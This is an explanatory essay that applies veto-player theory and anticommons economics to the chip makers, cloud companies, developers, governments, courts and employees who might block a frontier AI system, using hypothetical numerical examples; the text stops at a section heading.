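# Veto-player theory and the actors able to block frontier AI

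## What a veto player is and who can block a frontier AI system

Veto-player theory is a framework in political science for explaining how hard it is to change a policy. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement the change needs. As a rule, the more veto players there are, and the further apart their wishes, the less likely any large change becomes. Political scientists built the theory to compare parliaments, presidents and coalition governments. It can also apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time, because such a model depends on several organisations at once. Chip makers, cloud companies, the developer's own staff and at least one government each control something that the others need. If many actors can block a frontier AI system, they may restrain power over it, or they may mostly block one another and leave whoever already runs the system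 free to carry on. The outcome depends largely on which actors can really block something, and on what they can block.

The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor who must agree before a policy can change. The status quo is whatever continues if nobody agrees on a change. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, compared lawmaking in Greece and the United States. In Greece, a new law needs a vote of parliament. In the United States, it needs the approval of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, so a bill that the House and the president both want still fails if the Senate rejects it. However, two-thirds majorities in both chambers can override the president's veto.

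The president is an individual veto player. The House is a collective one. Its 435 members decide by majority, and no single member has a veto because a majority can form without any one of them. Similarly, a company's workforce as a whole might be able to stop a project even though no single engineer can. The parallel is loose because Tsebelis's collective players take votes that bind their members, and a workforce usually has no such vote.

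Most of the actors around an AI model are not named in any constitution, but they can still be veto players. Tsebelis counted the parties in a coalition government as veto players, alongside the chambers and presidents that a constitution names. He also allowed for courts, armies, powerful interest groups, and the representatives of workers and firms in countries where the government settles wages jointly with them. Even one person in a sensitive post can qualify, such as the chair of the US Senate's armed services committee, who blocked a nomination by one president and a policy of another. Tsebelis left these irregular players out of his comparisons between countries because he assumed they would cancel out over many issues and years, but he added that an analyst doing a case study has to find all of them. That applies to a study of frontier AI. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*,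 made an early attempt at such a case study when he applied the definition to military AI in the United States and counted three veto players: employees, the management of AI organisations and the government.

The hope that vetoes restrain power is much older than veto-player theory. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) traces it to Montesquieu, who thought that two chambers able to block each other protect liberty, and to James Madison, who expected a sinister combination to be less likely the more the two chambers differed. Tsebelis took no side on whether vetoes are good. He studied policy stability, the difficulty of significantly changing the status quo, and pointed out that whether people welcome stability depends on whether they like the status quo. In AI, a veto on change could protect a system already running in thousands of businesses or keep a finished model unreleased, depending on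 which is the status quo.

### How a frontier model is built and run

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the industry as a network of organisations in which upstream actors provide chips, compute, data or models to downstream ones. Compute here means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models.

The chain begins with machines that print circuits on silicon and factories that turn the silicon into specialised chips. The chips go into data centres. Some developers own their data centres and some rent capacity from cloud companies, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Meanwhile, developers' staff and outside data workers collect and clean a very large amount of text, images and other material.

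Pre-training comes next. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and each time it makes an error, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strength of the connections inside it. These strengths are numbers called weights, and together they hold what the model has learned. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. In post-training, staff then refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers, which takes less compute but a lot of skilled labour. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the same report's estimate.

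Training produces a set of files containing the model's weights. The developer stores the weights, loads them onto chips in a data centre and surrounds the model with other software, such as a chat interface and filters for harmful content. It can keep the weights closed and let customers reach the model over the internet, in which case the developer or its cloud company hosts every conversation, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. This choice determines who the operator is, meaning who runs the system day to day and can act without asking others first. The operator is normally the developer if the weights are closed, and anyone with a copy and suitable chips if they are published.

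Governments and courts usually supply none of these inputs. Instead, they permit, forbid or attach conditions, and they can do so at any step, though their chances of success vary widely. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and routine training already leaves many copies on many machines. Nobody can reliably prove to an outsider that every copy is gone. Most refusals are therefore more effective before training than after it, when a supplier whose agreement was once indispensable may have nothing left to withhold.

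### Telling a veto from other kinds of pressure

Real veto players can be hard to distinguish from actors who merely have influence. *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof 2003), a review of studies that had used the theory, calls this the problem of identification. An analyst who picks the players after the event can nearly always find a veto that fits the outcome. In one study of European pension reform, the British government made concessions despite its strong formal position, and the study preserved the veto-player explanation by dividing the executive into several players. The same problem arises with AI. If a company drops a project after its staff complain, the staff look like a veto player, but management may only have decided that the project was not worth the trouble.

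A stricter test has four parts: whether the actor's agreement is necessary, for which decision, for how long, and whether another supplier, worker, model or legal route could make the refusal ineffective. Most of this test can be drawn from Tsebelis's counting rules, though he did not set it out in this form.

An actor's agreement may be necessary for some decisions and not for others. In Germany, the upper chamber must agree to laws that concern the federal system but not to other laws, so Tsebelis counted either one or two institutional veto players there, depending on the bill. Similarly, a chip maker's agreement may be necessary for a new data centre but irrelevant to a model running on chips it sold two years ago. Necessity also depends on how broadly the decision is defined. A developer's agreement is clearly necessary for the release of its own unreleased model, but much less clearly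 necessary for some equally capable model to arrive.

It is harder to judge whether an actor that can only delay a decision is a veto player. Tsebelis did not count the upper chambers of Britain and Austria, because the lower chamber can eventually overrule them. Yet he also reported, from work with Jeannette Money, that the House of Lords had killed bills by delaying them until an election, after which the government dropped them. So delay is not a veto, but it can have the same effect when a deadline is close enough. A six-month hold on an AI model might be trivial or decisive, depending on what else happens in those six months.

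An actor's refusal does not block a measure if others can pass it another way without that actor's consent. In France, President Mitterrand faced a hostile majority in parliament and refused to sign the government's ordinances. The majority brought the same measures back as ordinary bills, which the president could not veto.

An actor may also hold a right to refuse but never be willing to use it. Ganghof distinguishes formal from effective veto power, and argues that an opposition party with the votes to block a minority government gains leverage only when its threat to do so is credible. A cloud company with a contractual right to cut off its largest customer is in much the same position, because it may not be willing to lose the revenue.

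Raising an operator's costs is not a veto. Barnett distinguishes developments that would make restraining AI more expensive for governments from those that would make it infeasible, and the same distinction applies to anyone trying to stop an operator. If a supplier's refusal doubles the price of chips and the operator pays, the refusal has not blocked the system. Protest is not a veto either. It may persuade the person who decides, sometimes with large effects, but that person remains free to ignore it.

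Resignation comes closer to a veto, since it withdraws something the employer needs. It becomes one only if enough people leave and nobody can replace them. Belfield judged in 2020 that AI organisations' staff had unusual bargaining power because skilled replacements were hard to find, though he expected the supply of trained people to grow. He defined bargaining power by the losses each side can impose on the other, so a workforce may have a great deal of it and still lack a veto. Employers may also come to depend less on their staff. Barnett argues that if AI systems can automate AI research, restrictions on human researchers will become much less effective. A refusal by those researchers would presumably become less effective for the same reason.

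### The actors and the doubts about each

Market shares roughly indicate where substitutes are scarce. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, compares the layers of the industry as of July 2026. ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet scanners, which print the finest circuits, and TSMC does 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory. The three largest cloud companies together hold 63% of their market, and the most used developer has 19% of frontier-model usage. The study also scores each layer on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares, on which a monopoly scores 10,000. Lithography scores about 10,000, packaging 8,100, cloud services 1,410 and models about 1,150. The scores for cloud services and models are roughly what seven and nine firms of equal size would produce.

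Substitutes are scarcest at the end of the supply chain farthest from the user. A company that makes chip-making machines can hold back future chips, but it cannot control the ones already in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a design that would change this, in which a chip needs a new cryptographic licence at intervals and stops working when its allowance runs out. Whoever issued the licences would then have some control over the use of chips as well as their supply.

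Cloud companies are close to the operator and can act at once by suspending an account, rationing chips or refusing to deploy a model. The same work on hardware governance rates such measures as highly feasible. But customers can move to a provider in a less regulated country or run the model on their own machines. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) nevertheless calls the big cloud companies indispensable, because nearly all AI deployments depend on their products. Like members of the House, the companies may be necessary as a group even though each is replaceable, and the group is a veto player only if its members can act together.

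Applied to six groups of actors, the test gives these provisional results.

| Actor | What its refusal might stop | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | New chips, and so future large training runs | Chips already sold go on working, and a trained model needs few of them |
| Cloud companies | Training or hosting on rented machines | The customer may switch provider or use its own hardware |
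| Developers | Training, release or continued service of their own model | A rival may offer a similar model; published weights are beyond recall |
| Governments | Training, sale or use in their territory, and exports from it | Other states may not join in, and copies of weights are hard to trace |
| Courts | A particular use, release or government order | They depend on someone bringing a case, and a new law may reverse the result |
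| Employees | Work that needs their skills | The employer may replace them or do without them |

Whether a court is a veto player depends on the kind of ruling. Tsebelis counts a court that interprets the constitution as an additional veto player, but a legislature with enough votes can overturn a court's reading of an ordinary statute.

A government often contains several veto players, and existing law determines who needs whose consent. If a developer must hold a licence before it releases a model, the licensing authority is a veto player over the release. When no law covers the release, the developer may go ahead, and officials who want to stop it may first need a new law, which two legislative chambers and a president can each refuse to approve.

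Two labels, which are not Tsebelis's own, distinguish these situations. A veto over use, such as the licence, requires the operator to get others' agreement before acting. A veto over correction, as in the case of the missing law, requires several parties to agree before anyone can stop or overrule the operator. The distinction matters because the two rules can have opposite effects on an operator's power. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a much more ambitious veto over use, in which chips that enforce agreed rules would let any one approver halt the whole industry. The paper suggests that this power could be a merit, even though it looks like a design defect, because AI development would then go ahead only with the consent of all major stakeholders.

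## How the formal model predicts change or deadlock

The formal model treats each possible policy as a point on a line. Each veto player has an ideal point, the policy it would choose if it could decide alone, and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to that point. The model also assumes, as Ganghof says of all veto-player approaches, that an actor with a veto will use it to further its own interests. Tsebelis admitted in 1995 that a real legislator may care whether a budget is above or below the ideal figure as well as how far off it is. He used only distance because the complication would make the argument harder to follow without changing its logic.

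Suppose the policy is how tightly outsiders limit the use of an AI model, from 0 for no limits to 10 for a complete shutdown. The status quo is 1, so the developer operates the model more or less as it likes. The developer would prefer 2, perhaps because a few common rules would reassure its customers. The cloud company that hosts the model would prefer 3, and the government 6. Any change needs the agreement of all three. These positions are hypothetical, and so is the assumption that all three must agree.

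### Positions, the winset and the core

The developer's ideal point is 2, one unit from the status quo, so it accepts anything from 1 to 3. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, give the general rule that a player with ideal point *p*, facing a status quo *q*, accepts everything between *q* and 2*p* − *q*, the point equally far from *p* on the other side. They count an indifferent player as accepting. The table applies the rule to these three players and to two more who join the example below.

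| Player | Ideal point | Accepts, if the status quo is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Developer | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Cloud host | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Employees | 5 | 1 to 9 |
| Government | 6 | 1 to 10 |

The winset is the set of alternatives that every veto player prefers to the status quo. With the developer, the cloud host and the government as veto players, it is the overlap of their three ranges, from 1 to 3. The limits can therefore tighten somewhat, but they cannot reach 4 because the developer would refuse, even though the cloud host and the government both prefer 4 to 1.

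Tsebelis uses the size of the winset, the set of proposals that can beat the status quo, as a proxy for policy stability. When the winset is small, it is less likely that any proposal in it also meets outside conditions such as a budget. The proposals in a small winset also lie close to the status quo, so if making a change takes effort, the players may not bother.

The core is the set of positions that the veto players cannot agree to leave, and unlike the winset, it does not depend on where the status quo is. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* (Tsebelis 2025) uses an equivalent definition, the set of points whose winset is empty. In one dimension, the core runs between the two most distant players, here from 2 to 6. If the limits stood at 4, the developer would want them looser and the government would want them tighter, so each would block the other. At 1, all three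 players want to move in the same direction, so some change is possible.

A large winset permits change but does not guarantee it, because the players may be busy with something else. The 2025 chapter therefore predicts that countries with rigid constitutions will all amend them rarely, while some countries with flexible ones will amend them often and others hardly at all. The same presumably holds for AI. The model can give a fairly firm reason to expect deadlock but a much weaker reason to expect action.

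### Why an extra veto may change nothing, or everything

Adding a veto player can never enlarge the winset, because the existing players must still accept any change. But the winset may stay the same. If the developer's employees gain a veto and their ideal point is 5, the winset is still 1 to 3, because they accept everything from 1 to 9. An added veto player changes nothing when its position lies among those of the existing players, which is called absorption.

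In one dimension, a veto player added between two others never objects to a change that both of them want. Suppose the original two prefer some policy to the right of the status quo. A player prefers that policy exactly when its ideal point lies to the right of the midpoint between the policy and the status quo, because the policy is then closer to it. The left-hand player's ideal point must therefore lie to the right of the midpoint. The added player's ideal point is further right still, so it prefers the new policy too. The same argument applies in reverse to a policy to the left of the status quo, starting from the right-hand player.

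If the status quo is at 1 and the proposal is at 2.8, the midpoint between them is 1.9. The developer, at 2, is just past the midpoint and therefore closer to the proposal, so it agrees. Anyone between the developer and the government must agree too. Tsebelis used the same midpoint in 2000 to prove the general case, which holds for any number of issues.

The cloud host, at 3, also lies between the developer and the government, so they absorb it too, leaving two of the four apparent veto players. An absorbed veto has no effect whatever the status quo, but the effect of the government's veto depends on where the status quo is. When it is 1, the government's veto has no effect because the government accepts everything the developer accepts. If the limits stood at 8, the developer would agree to abolish them, but the government would refuse anything below 4.

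Absorption depends on the players' positions, so it can end when those positions change. Under the same French constitution, the president's power to refuse government ordinances makes no difference when the president and the parliamentary majority come from the same camp, but a large difference when they come from different camps. If the employees in the example moved from 5 to 1.5, perhaps because they feared for their jobs, they would accept nothing above 2, and the winset would shrink to the range from 1 to 2.

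If a chip maker with an ideal point of 0.5 must also agree, no alternative to the status quo satisfies everyone, because the chip maker wants slightly looser limits and all the other players want tighter ones. The winset is empty, and the core now runs from 0.5 to 6, which includes the status quo of 1. The chip maker causes this deadlock even though its ideal point is only half a unit from the status quo, closer than any other player's.

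The number of veto players is a poor guide on its own. The four players here, the developer, the cloud host, the employees and the government, can agree on a change, while the chip maker and the developer are deadlocked even though there are only two of them. Tsebelis warned in 2002 that counting veto players may mislead because many of them may be absorbed by the others.

Similarly, moving one veto player further from another along a single line never enlarges the winset. Moving the government from 6 to 9 would not change the winset when the status quo is 1, but it would extend the core from 2–6 to 2–9, so the players could no longer agree to change a status quo of 7 or 8.

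Adding a substitute has the opposite effect to adding a veto. According to the 2025 chapter, an extra constraint on constitutional change never shrinks the core, and an alternative procedure never expands it. If an amendment needs either a referendum or the president's approval, its supporters can take whichever route is easier. Similarly, if a second chip maker with an ideal point of 4 could supply everything the first one does, the first would lose its veto and the winset would again be 1 to 3.

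Deadlock may also end when the players have more than one issue to settle. With two issues, ideal points lie on a plane, and each player accepts anything inside a circle centred on its ideal point and passing through the status quo. Suppose the second issue is public spending on data centres, which is now at 2 on a similar scale, and every player wants it at 5. The chip maker's ideal point is then about 3.0 units from the status quo. A package that sets the limits at 2 and the spending at 4 is only about 1.8 units away, so the chip maker accepts it. The extra spending more than makes up for the tighter limits. The other players accept the package too.

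Tsebelis does not allow players to trade their votes for promises on unrelated matters. He accepts that such deals happen, but argues that including them in a model makes almost any outcome possible and so rules out systematic analysis. Leaving them out is reasonable for comparing parliaments but less suited to the companies around an AI model. These companies can pay one another, so a deadlock that the formal model predicts among them is probably less secure.

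### Players made up of many people

The members of a parliament or a workforce have different ideal points. On a single issue, a group that decides by simple majority behaves like its median member. With two or more issues, there is usually no such member, and majority preferences can cycle, with one majority preferring A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

Tsebelis avoids the problem by using the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. A line on a plane is a median line if a majority of the group's members lie on it or to one side, and a majority also lie on it or to the other side. The yolk sits near the middle of the group. If its radius is *r* and the status quo lies a distance *d* from its centre, everything the group could prefer to the status quo lies within *d* + 2*r* of that centre. An individual's yolk has a radius of zero, so a group can accept policies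 slightly farther from the centre than one person located there would.

Cohesion is the similarity of the members' positions. A less cohesive group tends to have a larger yolk, which makes change easier because different majorities can form around different proposals. Tsebelis uses this to explain American health policy in the 1990s. In his account, President Clinton's ambitious plan failed because the positions of the president, the House and the Senate surrounded the status quo, but small changes were still possible because the two chambers were groups rather than individuals.

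Fixing the majority in advance removes this flexibility. In a parliament of five equal parties, any three can pass a law, and no party has a veto. If three of them form a stable coalition, each of the three becomes a veto player and the winset shrinks. The European Union instead reduced its number of veto players. Its member governments had decided unanimously, so each was a veto player, until the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting, which requires more than a simple majority. Hundreds of measures followed, and the members completed the single market within five years. By the same logic, three agencies that must each approve an AI model are three veto players, but they would count as one if they sat on a board that decided by majority vote.

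A higher threshold enlarges the core. The 2025 chapter gives the example of seven legislators with ideal points from 1 to 7. If five of the seven must agree, the core runs from 3 to 5. At 3, for instance, legislators 1, 2 and 3 oppose any move to the right, which leaves only four in favour. If six must agree, the core runs from 2 to 6. Under a simple majority, it would be the single point 4.

Qualified majorities also reverse the effect of cohesion. When nearly everyone has to agree, disagreement inside the group makes change harder, because the members with the decisive votes are further from the centre. Whether division makes a workforce or government more open to change therefore depends on its voting rule.

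Some groups need a qualified majority even though their rules do not mention one. In the US Senate, bills formally pass by simple majority, but ending a filibuster takes three-fifths of the members, so a minority party with enough seats is in effect a veto player. Absences can also raise the threshold. If a rule requires a majority of all members, a proposal needs two-thirds of those present when a quarter of the members are absent, and all of those present when half are absent.

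### Who makes the offer

The policy the players adopt within the winset from 1 to 3 depends on the agenda setter, the actor who makes a proposal that the others can only accept or reject. If the government proposes, and the chip maker has no veto, the result is 3, the point in the winset closest to the government's ideal point of 6. If the developer proposes, the result is 2, its own ideal point. The government accepts because it prefers 2 to 1.

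The status quo determines how much an agenda setter can gain. If there were no limits (a status quo of 0), the developer would accept anything up to 4, so the government could propose 4 and get it. A developer that expects a government proposal may therefore gain by tightening the limits a little beforehand, for example by inviting outside testers. If it moved the status quo from 1 to 1.5, the most it would then accept would fall from 3 to 2.5. This follows from the model's arithmetic and is not a finding about what developers do, but it suggests that a developer that can change the status quo alone has some power over the bargain even when others write the proposal.

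Agenda-setting power shrinks with the winset. Once the chip maker has a veto, it no longer matters who proposes, since nothing can pass.

Tsebelis thinks people often confuse a veto with the power to propose. The US president has a veto and gets much public attention, but Congress writes the bills and the president must accept or reject each one whole, which is why presidents keep asking for the power to veto single items. Tsebelis traces the distinction to the Roman historian Livy, who described the tribunes of the common people as objects of contempt because they could only protest by their veto while the other party held executive power. A company or workforce that can refuse proposals but not make them is in a similar position.

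If everyone knows everyone else's position, nobody needs to use a veto. Cameron and McCarty show that an agenda setter in this situation offers only what the others will accept, or makes no offer, so rare vetoes do not show that the power to veto is weak. In the example, the veto still moves the outcome from 6 to 3 when the government proposes. Cameron and McCarty also report Primo's (2002) finding that the result stays the same if the proposer can make new offers after each refusal, however patient or impatient the two sides are. Vetoes occur in the models when the proposer is unsure what the other side wants. A cloud company that has never refused a customer may therefore have had a large influence on what the customer asked for, or none, and its record of refusals is not enough to tell which.

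The model so far assumes that proposals take no resources to prepare. *Veto Players and Policy Development* (Hirsch and Shotts, 2023) changes that assumption. In its model, rival groups draft policies and can spend resources to improve a policy's quality, meaning features that everybody values, such as lower costs or better administration. A player's satisfaction is the policy's quality minus the squared distance between the policy and the player's ideal point, so a player may accept a good enough policy despite disliking its direction. On the scale above, the chip maker at 0.5 would accept a move from 1 to 2 if the new policy had at least 2 units of quality, while a chip maker at 0 would need at least 3.

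The effect of vetoes depends on how extreme the veto players are. When they are moderate, groups on both sides draft policies, but the vetoes dampen the competition between them. When they are somewhat extreme, the side that likes the status quo tends to stop drafting, while the other side has to produce something both moderate and good. Hirsch and Shotts find that a decision-maker in the centre can then end up better off than with no vetoes at all. When the veto players are very extreme, nobody drafts anything. The decision-maker's possible gain qualifies the simple model, in which a veto can only remove options, but it applies only where somebody can improve a proposal in ways that the objector also values. A chip maker worried about the cost of complying with limits might respond to better engineering, while one that objects to outside control on principle probably would not.

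### What happens if nobody agrees

The status quo in these examples has been the policy already in force, but Tsebelis notes that "default solution" would be the more accurate term. Failing to agree does not always preserve the present arrangement, since a law may expire or a permit may run out.

Suppose the model's permit is about to expire and the model must shut down without a new agreement, so the default is 10 instead of 1. All five players in the table have a veto and the same ideal points as before. The developer, the cloud host, the employees and the chip maker would now accept a very wide range of limits to avoid a shutdown, and the government would accept anything from 2 to 10. The winset, which was empty when the default was 1, now runs from 2 to 10. The outcome depends on who makes the proposal, since the government could get 6 and the developer could get 2.

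Tsebelis argues that people welcome stability when they like the status quo. He admits that this seems trivial, but he has been surprised by how often people ignore it. His examples are established civil rights, which most people want to be hard to change, and the old regime in France, where a small minority controlled the government. An outside shock can also reverse the judgement, since a policy that worked well before the shock may need to change quickly afterwards. In the example, the five vetoes protect weak limits if the status quo is at 1 and fairly strong limits if it is at 5. Stability in the law also has side effects, including more freedom for courts and officials when lawmakers cannot agree to overrule them.

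### The anticommons, where refusals have a price

Economists and lawyers have a separate theory of what happens when many people can refuse. Heller (1998), in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, asked why many Moscow shops stood empty after the end of communism while kiosks on the pavement outside were full of goods. Anyone who wanted a shop needed the consent of several parties, each of whom could refuse. Heller called this kind of case an anticommons, in which many owners can each exclude others from a scarce resource, so nobody has an effective right to use it and it goes to waste. It is the reverse of a commons, such as an open fishery, which people overuse because nobody can exclude anyone else.

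The economists Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, supplied the mathematics using the example of a car park near a village. Crowding makes each space worth less. If *Q* cars park there, a space is worth *a* − *bQ* to each driver, where *a* and *b* are constants. When parking is free, drivers keep arriving until a space is worth no more than the free parking a mile away. That happens at *a*/*b* cars, which Buchanan and Yoon call *Q*₀.

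Now let *n* people each sell a permit of a different colour, and require every driver to hold one of each. Drivers come until the value of a space equals the total price of the permits. Each seller sets a price *p* to maximise *p* × *Q*, treating the other prices as fixed. A small increase in *p* brings in more from each of the *Q* cars but drives away 1/*b* cars per unit of increase, each of them worth *p* to the seller. At the best price the gain equals the loss, so *Q* = *p*/*b*, or *p* = *bQ*. All *n* sellers make the same calculation, and the total price is *nbQ*. Setting that equal to the value of a space gives *nbQ* = *a* − *bQ*, and therefore

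*Q* = *Q*₀ / (*n* + 1).

If 120 cars would come when parking is free, and *a* is 120 and *b* is 1, the formula gives these results.

| Permit sellers | Price of each permit | Total price | Cars | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 2,700 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 9 | 12 | 108 | 12 | 1,296 |

The single owner's 60 cars are the efficient number here, because any more would cause too much crowding. Waste begins when there is a second seller. As the number of sellers grows, each charges less, but the total price rises because each ignores the sales the others lose when it raises its price. An AI service might face the same problem if it had to buy separate permissions from a chip maker, a cloud host, a model developer and the owners of its training data.

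In the anticommons model, an additional seller always reduces use, even one who wants the same thing as the existing sellers. In veto-player theory, by contrast, a new player with the same ideal point as an existing one is absorbed and makes no difference. The anticommons result comes from the pricing and depends on several assumptions that Tsebelis does not make. The sellers want revenue, they set their prices separately, and use can fall gradually, whereas a veto player only accepts or rejects a proposal. The exact fraction 1/(*n* + 1) also requires the value of a space to fall linearly as cars arrive.

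The sellers must also be unable to make a deal. If all of them merged or agreed on a joint price, they would restore the efficient result and earn more between them, but Buchanan and Yoon assume that such contracts are impracticable. That assumption may be fair for hundreds of owners of training data, but it is doubtful for a handful of large companies that already have contracts with one another. A later essay, also titled *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* and published by The Wealth of the Commons, argues that where an unlimited number of people can block each other, the state has to expropriate the fragmented rights or create new hybrid ones.

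Buchanan and Yoon cautiously extend the idea to regulators. Buchanan had heard in Sardinia of an investor who needed permits from the tourist board, a hotel agency, the wildlife agency and others to build a seaside resort. The pricing model fits such officials only in part, because they do not usually keep the money paid for permits and may be able to refuse only for a stated reason. A committed opponent may not want compensation at all. In that case no price will settle the dispute, and the outcome again depends on the actors' positions, as in Tsebelis.

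The two theories also start from different defaults. In the car park, nobody parks without permission, so a failure to agree leaves the spaces empty. This resembles a veto over use, where an AI developer needs several approvals before it can launch a model. With a veto over correction, the model is already running and stopping it requires several approvals. A failure to agree leaves the model in use, so the anticommons prediction of underuse does not apply.

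## When vetoes restrain an operator and when they protect it

Veto players restrain anyone who needs their agreement before acting. If someone can act first and the veto players must agree to reverse the action, their disagreements protect that person instead. Tsebelis developed this part of the theory to explain the freedom of courts and civil servants, who interpret and carry out laws that others write.

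### Why divided lawmakers give courts and officials more freedom

Lawmakers who dislike a court's interpretation of an ordinary statute can pass a new statute, but only if every veto player prefers it to the court's interpretation. If that interpretation lies in the core, at least one veto player will reject any replacement. Tsebelis concludes that a court can choose any interpretation in the core without fear that lawmakers will overrule it.

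His American example is the Supreme Court, which he credits with the country's most important political changes since the Second World War, including school desegregation and the rights to privacy and abortion. In his account, the Court could act because the House, the Senate and the president rarely agree on decisions of that size. The example fits the argument imperfectly, because these rulings interpreted the Constitution and no ordinary statute could have overruled them. The same logic applies, but even more players would have had to agree, because a constitutional amendment requires two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

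His European example is the Court of Justice. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, when European laws still needed unanimity, the Court made its most important decisions and did much of the work of integrating Europe. Its role declined after the switch to qualified majority voting.

Tsebelis and Garrett (2001), in *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union*, model seven EU governments, placed from 1 to 7 by how much integration they want. The Court or the Commission, the EU's executive, first decides how to apply a law. The decision survives if it lies inside the governments' core, the set of positions they cannot agree to change. Under unanimity, a Commission that wants more integration than any government can move policy almost to 7. If five governments must agree, it can move policy only to 5, and under a simple majority of the same seven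 governments it has no discretion.

Tsebelis extends the argument to officials, who can play divided lawmakers off against one another. He credits an earlier version to Hammond and Knott's *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?* (1996), which models policymaking by several institutions at once. He adds that divisions among lawmakers make independence possible, but judges and officials may not use it. He therefore expects their decisions to be more independent on average in countries with many veto players, but also to vary more.

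Moe and Caldwell (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Democratic Government*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. According to Tsebelis, they argue that Britain's parliamentary system should produce fewer bureaucratic rules and more independent officials than the American presidential system, where very detailed laws constrain officials.

Tsebelis thinks the two views are compatible. A single governing party has little reason to write detailed procedures into law, because it can instruct officials directly and the next government can easily change the law. Several veto players, by contrast, try to write their bargain into law while it still holds. How much they restrict officials depends on how far they agree. If they also disagree about procedures, they may pass only a general law, which leaves officials plenty of discretion.

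This reconciliation explains why a British official may have few written rules but little real independence. It doesn't explain which effect is larger in the United States, where divided lawmakers may restrict officials more at the start and correct them less afterwards. Tsebelis and Garrett answer a similar objection, that governments will restrict the Commission in advance. They point out that governments that must be unanimous will also find it harder to agree on the restrictions.

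### The same reviewers under two different rules

These works are about governments, and the application to AI below is an inference from their models. Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how widely an operator uses an AI system, so higher numbers now mean more use, not tighter limits. Current use is 4, and the operator wants 6.5. Two reviewers, perhaps a regulator and a cloud company, have ideal points of 3 and 7.

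If both reviewers must consent before use can change, they have a veto over use, and the operator stays at 4. The reviewer at 7 would approve an increase to 6.5, but the reviewer at 3 refuses any increase. The reviewer at 3 would like to cut use to 3, but the reviewer at 7 refuses.

Now suppose the operator may act first and both reviewers must agree to reverse its action, so each reviewer has a veto over correction. The operator raises use to 6.5 without asking. The reviewer at 3 wants to reduce it, but the reviewer at 7 prefers 6.5 to anything lower, so 6.5 stands.

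The reviewers disagree in the same way in both cases. Their disagreement keeps use at whatever level it has reached, and the rule determines whether the operator can change that level first. The table adds three other rules for comparison.

| Rule | Resulting level of use |
|---|---|
| Both reviewers must consent before any change | 4 |
| The operator acts first, and both reviewers must agree to reverse it | 6.5 |
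| The operator acts first, and either reviewer can restore the old level | 4 |
| The operator acts first, and the reviewer at 3 can set a new level alone | 3 |
| The operator acts first, and reviewers at 3, 5 and 7 can set a new level by majority | 5 |

A sole reviewer at 3 restrains the operator more than the two reviewers who must agree, and so do three reviewers who vote by majority. The third rule has the same result as a veto over use, except that the operator can use the higher level until someone objects. That delay could matter a great deal if the use does irreversible harm.

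Under the veto over correction, any level from 3 to 7 is safe for the operator. Adding a third reviewer at 9, who must also agree to any reversal, widens the safe range to 3–9. At 8, the first two reviewers would both want less use, but the new one would refuse any cut. An extra reviewer at 5 would change nothing, because 5 lies between the other reviewers' positions. Even a very strict reviewer at 1 would not lower the upper limit, since the reviewer at 7 could still block a reversal.

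The most permissive reviewer sets the upper limit when reviewers must agree on a correction, but the strictest sets it when they must agree in advance. For example, if advance approval were required from reviewers at 5 and 7, the reviewer at 5 would accept an increase from 4 to at most 6, which is as far from 5 as 4 is, and the view of the reviewer at 7 would not affect the limit.

The operator still has a reason to stay inside the safe range. Suppose it wants 9 and the reviewers are at 3 and 7. If it stops at 7, it keeps 7. If it goes to 8, the reviewer at 7 will accept anything from 6 to 8, so the reviewer at 3 can propose 6 and get it, leaving the operator one unit worse off than if it had stopped at 7.

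The reviewers' positions matter as well as the distance between them. If both became stricter and moved to 1 and 5, they would be as far apart as before, but the safe range would shift to 1–5 and the operator could no longer keep 6.5. Kim (2005), in *Political Institutions and Bureaucratic Autonomy in the U.S. Regulatory Policy Process*, found a similar pattern at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces American workplace-safety law. Enforcement levels mainly followed the direction in which the elected institutions moved, while the agency's autonomous choices depended on how far apart those institutions were. Officials can therefore respond to their overseers and still have some freedom.

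An operator might also try to choose its own reviewers. Napolio (2025), in *Executive Policymaking Coalitions, Veto Activation, and Collective Action*, used data on dozens of American agencies over 24 years and found that agencies make policy jointly when doing so involves more veto points in Congress. Committees then leave oversight to one another, and Congress finds the policy harder to overturn. By analogy, an AI operator that wants 8.5 would gain from adding the reviewer at 9, and could present the change as additional oversight. Whether the change actually added oversight would depend on what the new reviewer could do alone.

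Real institutions sometimes fall between the two rules. Tsebelis and Garrett describe committees of national representatives that reviewed how the Commission applied European laws. A management committee referred a decision to the governments only if a qualified majority of the committee disapproved, while a regulatory committee referred it unless a qualified majority approved. A divided management committee therefore let a decision through, and a divided regulatory committee sent it for review. Even after a referral, overturning the Commission took a qualified majority of the governments. About 80% of European legislation between 1987 and 1995 used no such committee.

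### The advantage of acting first

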